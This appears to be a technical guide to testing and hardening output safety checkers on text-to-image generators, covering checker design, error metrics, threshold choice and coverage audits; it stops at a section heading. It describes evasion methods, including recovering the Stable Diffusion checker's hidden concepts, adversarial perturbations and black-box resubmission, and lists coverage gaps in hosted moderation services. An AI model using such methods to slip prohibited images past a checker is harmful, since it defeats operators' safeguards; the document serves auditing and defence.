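# Evasion of output safety checkers in diffusion image generators: testing and hardening

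## What an output checker does

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including the openly published Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which are neural networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. People sometimes ask generators for sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited images, and generators sometimes produce them when nobody asked. Operators therefore put safety checks around the model. The last of these is the output checker, a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into classes) that either passes the finished image to the user or blocks it.

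A checker can err by passing an image that the operator prohibits or by blocking one that the operator permits. Some users search for prohibited images that a checker will pass. Researchers and auditors run the same kind of search so that operators can measure and fix the weakness.

### From request to delivery

Suppose that a user asks a hosted generator, one that runs on a company's own servers, for a picture of a crowded beach in summer. In a service that uses a latent diffusion model, the request goes through these steps:

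1. A prompt filter checks the user's text before the service generates anything. If the text breaks the operator's policy, the request ends here.
2. A text encoder converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers by which a model represents the content of a text or an image.
3. The generator fills a latent with random noise. The latent is a compressed array in which the model builds the image before any pixels exist. A neural network, guided by the text embedding, estimates how much of the array is noise, and the program removes some of it. This repeats until the array holds a clean image in compressed form.
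4. A decoder expands the latent into pixels.
5. The output checker takes the pixels and passes or blocks the image.
6. The service delivers the image, or shows a refusal in its place.

Developers gradually add noise to training images and train the network to reverse the process, often with text as a guide (El Khader, Al Bouzidi et al., *DiffGuard*, 2024).

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that checks a request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A "safety reasoning model", which takes both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator, and checks the final image before the user sees it. OpenAI does not say whether the generator is a diffusion model, but an output checker works on the finished image, so it can be used with any kind of generator. The system has changed gradually, and the *ChatGPT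 Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) traced its core to the safety system used for Images 1.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6.

A prompt filter probably takes less computation than an output checker, because a prompt is short and an image is large. That was one reason El Khader and colleagues chose to build a prompt filter. But a prompt filter checks only the words. The beach request contains nothing objectionable, yet the generator may still put an unclothed person in the picture. The output checker is the only check in the chain that examines the image the user will receive.

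### Checkers on downloadable models

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and generate images privately. The output checker is a separate module that the program calls after decoding the image, so whoever runs the program can skip it.

Stability AI announced a controlled release of the model for researchers on 10 August 2022 and published it 12 days later. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers added the checker only three days before the public release. Some later versions came without one. Hugging Face hosts the model and maintains software for running it. In a thread on its forum, *SDXL Safety Checker*, a respondent confirmed that the standard software for the SDXL version did not include the checker and explained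 how to add it. A participant in another thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, did not think the checker was specific to any one version of Stable Diffusion. The checker's design supports that view, since it needs only the image from the generator.

A person who runs the weights at home can switch off the checker, so evasion matters mainly on hosted services, where the operator controls it. These services include products that small businesses build on downloaded weights. If such a business uses a published checker unchanged, attackers can practise on their own copy before they try the live service.

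### The Stable Diffusion checker, step by step

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the best-understood output checker because Hugging Face (2023) publishes its code and researchers have studied it in detail. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The checker compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is their dot product after each is scaled to length one. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

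1. The program adjusts the pixel values so that their average and spread resemble those of CLIP's training images.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The program compares this embedding with three stored embeddings for "special care" concepts, each with its own threshold. If the similarity to any of them exceeds its threshold, the program sets an adjustment of 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at zero.
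4. The program compares the image embedding with 17 further stored embeddings, one for each prohibited concept, and computes for each: score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment.
5. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the checker blocks the image and the user receives a black one.

The stored embeddings come from short pieces of text. This works because CLIP places a caption near the images that fit it, so the embedding of a word such as "nude" should lie close to the embeddings of nude pictures. Rando and colleagues list thresholds for the 17 concepts that range from 0.18 to 0.22, with most at 0.19.

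**Example – the effect of a special-care match**

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to the concept "nude", whose threshold is 0.19. Its score is 0.185 − 0.19, or −0.005, so the checker passes it if no other concept matches. A second image has the same similarity to "nude" but also matches a special-care concept, which adds 0.01 to its score. The score is then 0.005, and the checker blocks the image.

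Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. A special-care match only makes the checker stricter about the 17 prohibited concepts and never blocks an image by itself.

Anyone who rebuilds the checker for an audit should follow the published code rather than the pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix, which applies the adjustment the wrong way round, although their main text describes it correctly. One function in the code has "distance" in its name but returns a similarity, so a higher value means a closer match. The code computes a score for every concept but returns only a yes or no for each image. An operator who wants to know which concept caused a block, or how close a passed image came to being blocked, has to change the code to keep the scores.

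The adjustment is also the simplest control an operator has. It starts at zero, and according to a comment in the code, raising it strengthens the filter but also blocks more harmless images. Boykis (2022), in a blog post explaining the code, wrote that content safety remained "a very human-judgment driven task" despite the deep learning around it. Consistent with this, natolambert described the thresholds as "hand-engineered" in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contribution to the model's documentation.

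### How researchers recovered the hidden concepts

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words they were computed from. According to the documentation, they hid the concepts "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". In the discussion beneath natolambert's contribution, a user asked for at least broad hints of what the checker detected besides nudity.

Rando and colleagues identified the concepts behind the stored embeddings with a dictionary attack, a method for recovering a weak password from its scrambled form by scrambling likely passwords until one matches. They ran the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of profanities, names of body parts and the names of large Reddit communities through CLIP's text encoder. A cosine similarity of 1 between an entry's embedding and a stored one meant that they had found the concept. When no single word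 matched exactly, they guessed at phrases that combined the closest words. The developers had not documented which version of CLIP they had used, so the researchers had to look for it in unfinished code changes. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card.

The attack recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. The best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Two of the three special-care concepts also matched exactly, and all three described children. After the paper came out, readers pointed Rando and colleagues to a list in a little-known repository of LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. One of these referred to a naked child, but the researchers had guessed a naked person, so a guess with a similarity of 0.93 had still missed an important part of the meaning.

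All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not cover violence. Rando and colleagues based their case against secret filters mainly on this finding. A developer who built a product on Stable Diffusion in 2022 could not have known from the documentation that it needed a separate check for gore. The researchers also cited a long-standing rule of computer security that a system should stay secure even when outsiders know how it works, and they warned that a hidden list could be used for censorship without anyone noticing. They recommended that developers document their filters, publish known failures as software vendors publish vulnerabilities, and name a contact for people who find new ones. They thought removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent more harm than any output filter.

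The people responsible for the checker acknowledged to Rando and colleagues that it was far from perfect, but gave a different reason for the secrecy: they wanted to spare users from reading explicit terms. Rando and colleagues accepted the point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it. For a downloadable checker they are surely right, since uncovering the secret took only a minute of computing. A hosted service is better protected because outsiders never receive its stored embeddings and so cannot run this attack. The argument about coverage still applies, though, because customers cannot fill a gap they do not know about. Publishing the code does not guarantee full documentation either. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the entries for training data, testing and results all read "More information needed".

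### Other designs

Other checkers differ in what they return, and this determines what an operator can do with the result.

Several output checkers attach a small trained classifier, known as a head, to CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image classifiers, describes two. MultiHeaded has five heads and returns a separate result for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on 800 labelled images, all generated by text-to-image models. LAION's NSFW detector has a single head and returns a score for sexual content and nudity, which LAION uses to rate the images in its datasets. In both classifiers, the heads learn to recognise prohibited content from labelled images, so the operator does not have to describe it in words.

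Q16 also uses CLIP but compares each image with two learned prompts. Its developers started with one sentence for positive images and one for negative images, then adjusted the sentences' embeddings to best separate the pictures in SMID, a set of 2,941 images that volunteers had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. Q16 gives each image the label of the closer prompt. This single label covers a wide range of harms but does not tell an operator which one is present. SMID also contains almost no explicit nudity, so *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) paired Q16 with NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it.

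NudeNet contains a detector that locates exposed body parts and a classifier that labels the whole image as explicit or not. Detecting individual body parts lets an operator write a finer policy. Schramowski, for example, counted exposed genitalia as inappropriate but allowed pictures that were merely provocative. Qu and colleagues tested only NudeNet's whole-image classifier, so their results don't measure the detector's performance.

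Instead of running a model, an operator can send images to a hosted moderation service and receive a judgement back. OpenAI offers such a service, and jack.k noted in *Multimodal / Vision Safety Alignment*, a thread on the company's user forum, that its moderation interface accepts images as well as text. This is convenient, but the provider chooses the categories and controls the model, so the operator can usually adjust only how it acts on the result.

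Vision-language models take an image and written instructions and answer in text, so the operator can set out a policy in ordinary language and change it without training anything. The answer must then be converted into a decision. Qu and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and they treated a refusal to answer as unsafe. The wording of the instructions affected accuracy. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, explained below) of 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe. The score rose to 0.68 when they defined the prohibited categories, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to set aside its own definition.

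### Counting the errors

All the common measures come from four counts. The figures below are invented, for a test of 1,000 images of which 100 are prohibited.

| | Checker blocks | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted images | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of prohibited images that the checker blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of prohibited images that it passes, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that it blocks, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are prohibited, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71.

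Precision and F1 depend on how common prohibited images are in the test. Suppose the same checker, with the same recall and false positive rate, processes 100,000 images, of which 100 are prohibited. It blocks 80 of the prohibited images and 4,995 permitted ones, so its precision falls below 2%. An F1 score from a test set with many prohibited images is therefore a poor guide to how often a live service will block its users by mistake. The Next Web reports OpenAI's unaudited figure of more than 3 billion images a week. If nearly all of those are permitted, a false positive rate of 1% would block about 30 million of them.

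False positives can also be more common for some people than for others. When Rando and colleagues generated non-explicit pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the Stable Diffusion checker blocked 8 out of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen images are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance, and the researchers traced it to an association inside CLIP. Schramowski left this checker out of his evaluation because of its high false positive rate.

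Two more measures describe deliberate evasion. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's definition of a successful attack, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the definitions agree. Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified after someone alters them. If alterations get 20 of the 80 blocked images in the table past the checker, robust accuracy on prohibited images is 75% (60 of 80). This figure leaves out the 20 prohibited images the checker originally missed. If those still pass after being altered, recall on the altered images is 60% (60 of 100).

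Companies often report a figure for the whole service rather than for the output checker alone. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. Across the larger group of prompts, the Sunburst version of the model produced a safe image for 77.0%, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and a prohibited image would have reached the user for 1.09%. The last figure is not the output checker's miss rate, because it is a share of all the prompts, including the 77% that led to harmless pictures. Of the prompts that ended in either a block or a prohibited image, about 4.7% got through, but even that figure combines the effects of the output checker and the earlier checks. The previous version let through 1.64% of all prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

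### Why a checker misses an image

A checker can miss a prohibited image because it does not cover the image's category. The Stable Diffusion checker has no concept for violence, and Q16 has hardly any training examples of nudity. A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because the scores measure something else, so the operator has to add a category or a second checker. Qu and colleagues compared each classifier's documentation and training data with 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy before testing it, and an auditor can begin the same way. Covering a category does not guarantee accurate detection. Q16 and NudeNet together cover most of the 11 categories but reached an F1 score of only 0.665 on those.

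In other cases the checker covers the category, but the image is unlike its training images. Many checkers were trained on photographs and are now used on generated images, which include paintings and grids of small pictures. For sexual content, Qu and colleagues found that the F1 score of LAION's detector fell from 0.683 on real-world images to 0.678 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. The score of MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. This is good evidence that training data matters, but it doesn't show that training data explains the whole gap, because the two sets of images came from different websites and differed in other ways too. Checkers that reduce a whole picture to one embedding have a related weakness, because a crowded scene can outweigh a small prohibited detail.

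Finally, an attacker may have searched for an image that the checker misclassifies. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the checker's parameters, can compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image that makes the checker misclassify it. Qu and colleagues did this in at most 100 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01. They found that classifiers trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the easiest to fool, and that most classifiers were more vulnerable on generated images than on real ones. An attacker with black-box access cannot see the parameters but can submit many requests and keep the images that pass.

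Gaps in coverage and unfamiliar images cause misses in ordinary use, and an operator can estimate how often by checking a sample of delivered images. Some users also search deliberately for images the checker will miss, and the number they find depends on how hard they try. A checker that rarely misses images in ordinary use may still fail quickly when a user tries to evade it, so an auditor needs to test for evasion separately.

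## Measuring how much a checker misses

An auditor should first measure how a checker performs when nobody is trying to evade it. Otherwise, when an image gets through during an evasion test, the auditor cannot tell whether the evasion worked or the checker would have missed that image anyway. This baseline test has five steps:

1. Write down what the service prohibits, category by category, with examples from both sides of the line.
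2. Collect images from the generator that the checker will guard.
3. Ask people to label every image against the written policy.
4. Use one part of the labelled images to choose the threshold.
5. Run the checker on the remaining images and report recall and false positive rate for each category, with the number of images behind each figure.

The last two steps need different images because a threshold tuned to one set usually looks better on that set than on new images.

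### Collecting the images

A prompt does not reliably show what the resulting image contains. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used a language model to turn news captions into requests for prohibited images, then sent them to five downloadable generators with the external safety filters switched off. People found violence in 89.2% of the images from the gore prompts, but sexual content in only 47.6% of those from the sexual prompts. Some images broke a rule that the prompt had not targeted. For example, 71.9% of the images from self-harm prompts contained violence. Labellers should therefore look at the image alone and check it against every category.

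Some test sets allow only one category per image. *SafeVision* (2025) describes VisionHarm-C, a test set that allows several. It contains 2,863 hand-labelled images, of which 2,213 came from generators and more than 300 have more than one label. Multiple labels let an auditor see whether a checker blocked an image for the right reason.

Finding prohibited images in a random sample of a service's output takes a lot of labeling. If 1% of the output is prohibited, people have to label about 30,000 images to find 300. Teams can label fewer images if they measure recall on images from prompts written to produce prohibited content, and measure the false positive rate on a random sample of ordinary output. Some teams review only the images that their checker blocked, which measures its precision but not how many prohibited images it misses.

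### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench by searching two public collections. The real-world pictures came from LAION-5B, a very large set of web images and captions, and the generated ones came from Lexica, an online gallery. The 158 search terms came from the definitions of the 11 prohibited categories and from examples a language model suggested. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images.

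Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third voted where they disagreed. The team discarded 2,786 images that nobody could judge, such as blurry pictures. Of the remaining 10,146 images, 4,048 (40%) were unsafe. The team discarded 29% of the images from Lexica and 13% of those from LAION-5B. A live checker has to pass or block images like the discarded ones too, so an auditor who leaves them out should at least report how many there were.

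Of the eight classifiers, only the three based on vision-language models covered all 11 categories and received an overall score. GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.709, followed by the openly published models InstructBLIP at 0.559 and LLaVA at 0.549. On generated images alone, GPT-4V scored 0.707, InstructBLIP 0.589 and LLaVA 0.634. The specialised classifiers could be compared with these models only on the categories they covered. For sexual content, the four that covered it scored between 0.624 and 0.785, compared with 0.847 for GPT-4V. The Stable Diffusion checker scored highest of the four, but its score fell from 0.833 on real-world images to 0.727 on generated ones.

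These models date from 2024 or earlier, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing a checker today. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20 per 1,000 images, or $20,000 a day for a service that generates a million images daily. The test's design remains more useful than its scores, but even its safe images came from searches for unsafe content, so many of them are probably borderline. They help show what a checker confuses, but a false positive rate measured on them would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

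### Newer figures from October 2026

For their own test, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used 1,500 generated images, 250 from each of the five kinds of harmful prompt and 250 from the original news captions. At least four people rated each image in five categories, on a scale of no, mild, moderate and extreme. The researchers averaged the ratings and counted everything from mild upwards as prohibited. They tested Google's openly published moderation model, ShieldGemma, and two hosted services, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition, all at a threshold of 0.5. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets.

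| Category | ShieldGemma | OpenAI moderation | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.1% (10.0%) | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) |
| Violence | 37.2% (59.3%) | 68.6% (93.4%) | 63.4% (93.7%) |
| Self-harm | 58.5% (9.4%) | 14.9% (93.3%) | 64.9% (17.5%) |
| Hate speech | 56.0% (22.4%) | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100.0%) |
| Stereotypes | 31.7% (9.9%) | 8.2% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The researchers' summary, high precision but low recall, fits OpenAI's service on sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Rekognition on violence and hate speech. In the other ten combinations of checker and content type, precision was below 65%, and often far below. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service had no category for hate speech or stereotypes, so the researchers used each checker's highest score from any category it did have. These two checkers' low figures on hate speech and stereotypes mostly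 reflect the missing categories.

The study doesn't report false positive rates, but an auditor can calculate them from its other figures. About 184 of the 1,500 images contained sexual content, and Rekognition flagged about 130 of them. Since its precision was 64.7%, it must have flagged about 201 images in all, including 71 with no sexual content. Dividing 71 by the 1,316 images without sexual content gives a false positive rate of about 5%. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for OpenAI's service and 25% for ShieldGemma. Rekognition found more than twice as many sexual images as OpenAI's service but raised about 70 more false alarms.

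The counts also show why an auditor should not rely on agreement with human labels. OpenAI's service missed about 128 of the sexual images, or 70%, and wrongly flagged one other image, yet it agreed with the human labels on 91% of all the images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used agreement on 400 generated images to choose among three checkers. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the earlier Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and a hosted moderation service on 89.2%. The hosted service was a reasonable choice, but even with 89.2% agreement it could have missed a large share of the harmful images if most of the 400 were harmless.

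### Choosing the threshold

A low recall can mean that the checker cannot recognise the content or that the threshold is too high. AUC-ROC helps to separate these two causes because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one. A value of 1 means that every prohibited image scores higher than every permitted one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

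OpenAI's service reached an AUC-ROC of 0.95 for self-harm, although its recall was only 14.9%. It usually scored self-harm images higher than other images, but most of their scores were below the 0.5 threshold, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools had an AUC-ROC between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would help.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the tools' limitations persist at every threshold. That is true for stereotypes and largely for hate speech, but it overstates the limitations of OpenAI's service for sexual content (AUC-ROC 0.92), violence (0.94) and self-harm. In those three categories, much of the low recall comes from using a threshold of 0.5 without first testing other values.

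ShieldGemma's AUC-ROC for sexual content was 0.50, which is surprising because the model has a category for it. An auditor would normally suspect a mistake in the set-up, but *Going PLACES* (2026) found a similar pattern with ShieldGemma 2. In that project, people in the Global South looked for harmful outputs from image generators. Sexual images were the hardest for the model to detect and violent ones the easiest. Of all the images that participants had found harmful, the model rated 55.5% as safe. Its default policy covers only violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so some of these misses are again due to a gap in coverage.

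The right threshold also depends on how many prohibited images the service generates.

**Example – a million images a day**

If a service generates a million images a day and 1% of them are prohibited, a checker with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will block 9,500 of the 10,000 prohibited images and miss 500. It will also block 9,900 of the 990,000 permitted images, so more than half of the images it blocks will be permitted.

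The operator considers a lower threshold that would raise recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%. The checker would then pass 100 prohibited images a day and block 49,500 permitted ones. For each additional prohibited image it caught, it would wrongly block 99 permitted ones.

An operator might accept that exchange for sexual images of real people but reject it for mild cartoon violence, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives a newer total of 4 billion images a week. At the invented rates in the first part of the example, a service of that size would deliver 2 million prohibited images a week.

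### How many images a test needs

A small test can make a checker look perfect.

**Example – no misses in 300 images**

If a checker blocks all of 300 independent prohibited images, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is no higher than about 1%. A checker with a true miss rate of p has a (1 − p)^300 chance of blocking every image, which is about 5% when p is 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of images gives a quick estimate of this limit. To show that a miss rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 prohibited images without a single miss. The uncertainty can be larger when there are some misses. A measured recall of 90% has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way with 100 images, and about 2 points with 1,000. These numbers apply to each category separately, so supporting the 1% claim for every category in an 11-category policy takes at least 3,300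 prohibited images, 300 for each.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt usually aren't. If a checker passes one, it will probably pass others that look much the same. Thirty prompts with ten images each therefore give less information than 300 prompts with one image each. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) handles repeated images by reporting both the share of all images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. The second rate matters for any service that offers several images per request, because the user needs only one unsafe image to get through.

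### When labellers disagree

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of images and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every image.

Qu and colleagues describe agreement between the UnsafeBench labellers as moderate, with a kappa of 0.47. The labellers were all authors on the study and had read the same definitions, so they disagreed often even under favourable conditions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found much closer agreement on violence (0.85), sexual content (0.85) and self-harm (0.80) than on stereotypes (0.62) and hate speech (0.61). The two studies used different scales and mixtures of images, so the difference in agreement does not prove that one team labelled more carefully. All eight raters in the later study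 were of Greek cultural background. People from elsewhere might agree with one another just as closely but classify different images as hate speech.

Changing which images count as violations changes a checker's measured performance, even though the checker stays the same. Giakoumoglou and colleagues repeated their analysis with mild images counted as permitted. For sexual content, a mild image might show a suggestive pose or clothing without nudity. Recall rose from 30.4% to 44.4% for OpenAI's service and from 70.7% to 81.5% for Rekognition. Rekognition's precision fell from 64.7% to 50.2% because some of the images it had correctly flagged now counted as false alarms. The figures from this repeated analysis are the relevant ones for an operator that allows swimwear and suggestive poses.

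A majority vote gives every image a single label, but the operator should also keep the individual votes. Recall on images that every labeller marked as prohibited is the clearest measure of the checker itself. If many of the checker's misses are images the labellers disagreed on, the operator may need to rewrite the policy before retraining.

### What developers publish

In April 2026, OpenAI published separate figures for its output checker in the Images 2.0 system card. It ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images, both in the model's standard mode and in a thinking mode that reasons before drawing. It then recorded which images each safety layer would have caught.

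| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images judged prohibited | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the output checker | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt checks | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all images that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

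The output checker missed 12.7% of the prohibited images in standard mode and 23.1% in thinking mode. Thinking mode still matches standard mode's overall safety figure in the bottom row because it turns more of the harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the checker has fewer prohibited images to catch. The remaining prohibited images may be subtler and harder to recognise, but OpenAI does not explain the lower recall. OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly in thinking mode to collect enough prohibited images, so the 464 images are not fully independent.

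The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 no longer separates the output checker from the other layers, but it gives results by category. For the Sunburst version, OpenAI reports that a prohibited image would have reached the user for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 2.86% of those about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Among only the prompts that ended in either a block or a prohibited image, the rates are about 0.6% for sexual prompts and 22% for wrongdoing prompts.

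The result for extremism was 0.00%. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for extremism would fit a set of only 39 prompts. Zero failures in 39 attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November. According to Arab48's Arabic news report *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), the company tested it with 3,077 difficult prompts. The safety system missed prohibited images at rates of 1.72% for the Sunburst version and 2.14% for the faster Flare version, probably as shares of all prompts, as in the previous card. The overall differences from Images 2.5 were not statistically significant.

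Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs. Arab48 reports that OpenAI warned an animation can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames, even if each frame is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that such cases remain difficult to detect. An auditor of an animation service should therefore ask people to label whole animations as well as individual frames.

None of these cards gives a false positive rate for ordinary requests, so a reader cannot tell how many harmless images the system blocked. This matters because a system that blocked everything would score perfectly on prohibited images. The prompts were also a fixed set, so the figures do not show what happens when a user studies each refusal and tries again. OpenAI warns that the results do not represent ordinary traffic.

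Outside testers see only an image or a refusal, so they cannot tell which layer blocked the request. *FVH-Bench* (2026) sent the same prompts to 11 hosted generators and counted safety refusals separately from technical failures. Any outside test should do the same, because counting server errors as blocks overstates how safe the service is.

### Using a model as the judge

Labelling by hand is slow, so many researchers let a model decide which images are prohibited, but the choice of model can change the number they find by a factor of ten. *No Safe Dose* (2026) used four models to judge the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard rated 1.21% of them unsafe, ShieldGemma 1.72%, the Stable Diffusion checker 2.43% and Llama Guard 3 12.76%. No set of human labels covers all those images, so it is unclear from this comparison which model was most accurate.

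A checker should never supply the labels for its own test. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* counts an image as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. An operator that tested this pair of checkers against those labels would measure a recall of 100%, even though the pair makes many mistakes when judged against the human labels in UnsafeBench.

A judge from the same model family as the checker causes a milder form of this error. Models that share training data or an image encoder are likely to miss some of the same prohibited images. If the judge labels a prohibited image as permitted, the checker's failure to block it isn't counted as a miss.

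**Example – a judge that shares the checker's weakness**

A test set contains 1,000 prohibited images. The judge labels 900 of them as prohibited, and the checker blocks 810 of those 900, so the auditor reports a recall of 90%. The judge misses the other 100, and the checker, which comes from the same family as the judge, blocks only 10 of them. In total, the checker blocks 820 of the 1,000 images, so its true recall is 82%.

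If the checker had blocked 90 of the 100 overlooked images, the reported recall would have been correct. A judge that makes mistakes can therefore still give a fair estimate if its mistakes are unrelated to the checker's.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors, but a grader that cannot recognise a symbol will probably miss it all ten times. OpenAI does not say how closely the grader is related to the safety model it graded.

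An operator can check for this problem by having people label a random sample of the images that both the judge and the checker passed. Even a small share of prohibited images among them can matter. In standard mode, OpenAI's grader classified 2,427 images as harmless. If 1% of those were prohibited and neither safety layer had caught them, there would be about 24 more misses, nearly doubling the 27 that OpenAI counted.

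## Violence, hate symbols and real people

Most checkers cover sexual content. Fewer cover violence, self-harm or hate, and hardly any can detect whether a real person agreed to appear in a picture. An auditor should look for these gaps before measuring recall, to avoid mistaking a missing category for poor accuracy.

### Auditing coverage

A coverage audit puts the written policy beside the categories of each checker:

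1. Split the policy into items that a person could look for in an image. "Violence" might become blood, weapons, corpses and physical attacks.
2. List each checker's categories from its documentation and, where the developer describes it, its training data.
3. Record whether each category applies to finished images, since some apply only to text.
4. Put the policy items and the checkers in a table, and mark every cell where a checker has no matching category.
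5. Test the remaining cells with labelled images.

Qu and colleagues tabulated which of UnsafeBench's 11 categories of unsafe image each classifier covered. Q16 covered nine, MultiHeaded five and LAION's detector two, while NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker covered only sexual content. Q16's developers describe its target as "morally negative" images, so the researchers checked its training data to see what that meant. They found concepts such as harm, inequality and degradation, and matched these to UnsafeBench's categories.

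The last step matters because a classifier can nominally cover a category but detect it poorly. Qu and colleagues assumed that GPT-4V covered all 11 categories because the list came from OpenAI's policy. They assumed the same of LLaVA and InstructBLIP because both were trained on material that GPT-4V generated. But LLaVA's F1 score for spam was only 0.054.

### What the hosted services cover

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its moderation service, lists 13 categories. Six apply to images: one for sexual content, two for violence and three for self-harm. The other seven, which include hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, apply only to text. OpenAI says these seven receive a score of 0 when an operator sends an image without text.

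A log of scores can make it look as if the service checked an image for hate and found none. The response also lists the types of input used for each score, and this list is empty when the service did not assess the category. In OpenAI's example, some text-only categories have an empty list but scores slightly above zero, so a program should check the list instead of looking for zeros.

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, used UnsafeBench to test whether altered images could get past OpenAI's service. They kept only the sexual, violent and self-harm images. The service does not support the other categories, so if it missed an altered image in one of them, testers could not tell whether the alteration was the reason.

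AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* divides Amazon Rekognition's hate symbol labels into Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist. Rekognition also has a Self-Harm label, but it puts hanging under Corpses and has a separate label for emaciated bodies, so a policy on suicide and eating disorders needs at least three labels.

Version 7 of Rekognition also renamed some labels. For example, the top-level label "Explicit Nudity" became "Explicit". A program that looked only for the old name at that level would have stopped blocking explicit images after the update. Operators should repeat the coverage audit whenever a provider changes its model or labels.

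Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. It has none for hate or self-harm. Google uses a longer list of filters for images made by its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud, the filters on finished images include hate, violence and celebrities, while those for toxic, vulgar and dangerous content apply only to prompts. Google's policy also prohibits images that facilitate self-harm, but no listed filter has that name. Google may cover self-harm under a broader heading such as "prohibited content", but a customer could find out only by testing.

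The table brings these findings together. The entries for Q16 and MultiHeaded follow Qu and colleagues.

| Checker | Violence | Self-harm | Hate | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | None | None | None | None |
| Q16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| MultiHeaded | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| OpenAI moderation | Yes | Yes | Text only | None |
| Amazon Rekognition moderation | Yes | Yes | Symbols | None |
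| Google SafeSearch | Yes | None | None | None |
| Google's filters on Gemini images | Yes | None by name | Yes | Celebrities |

### The gap in the Stable Diffusion checker

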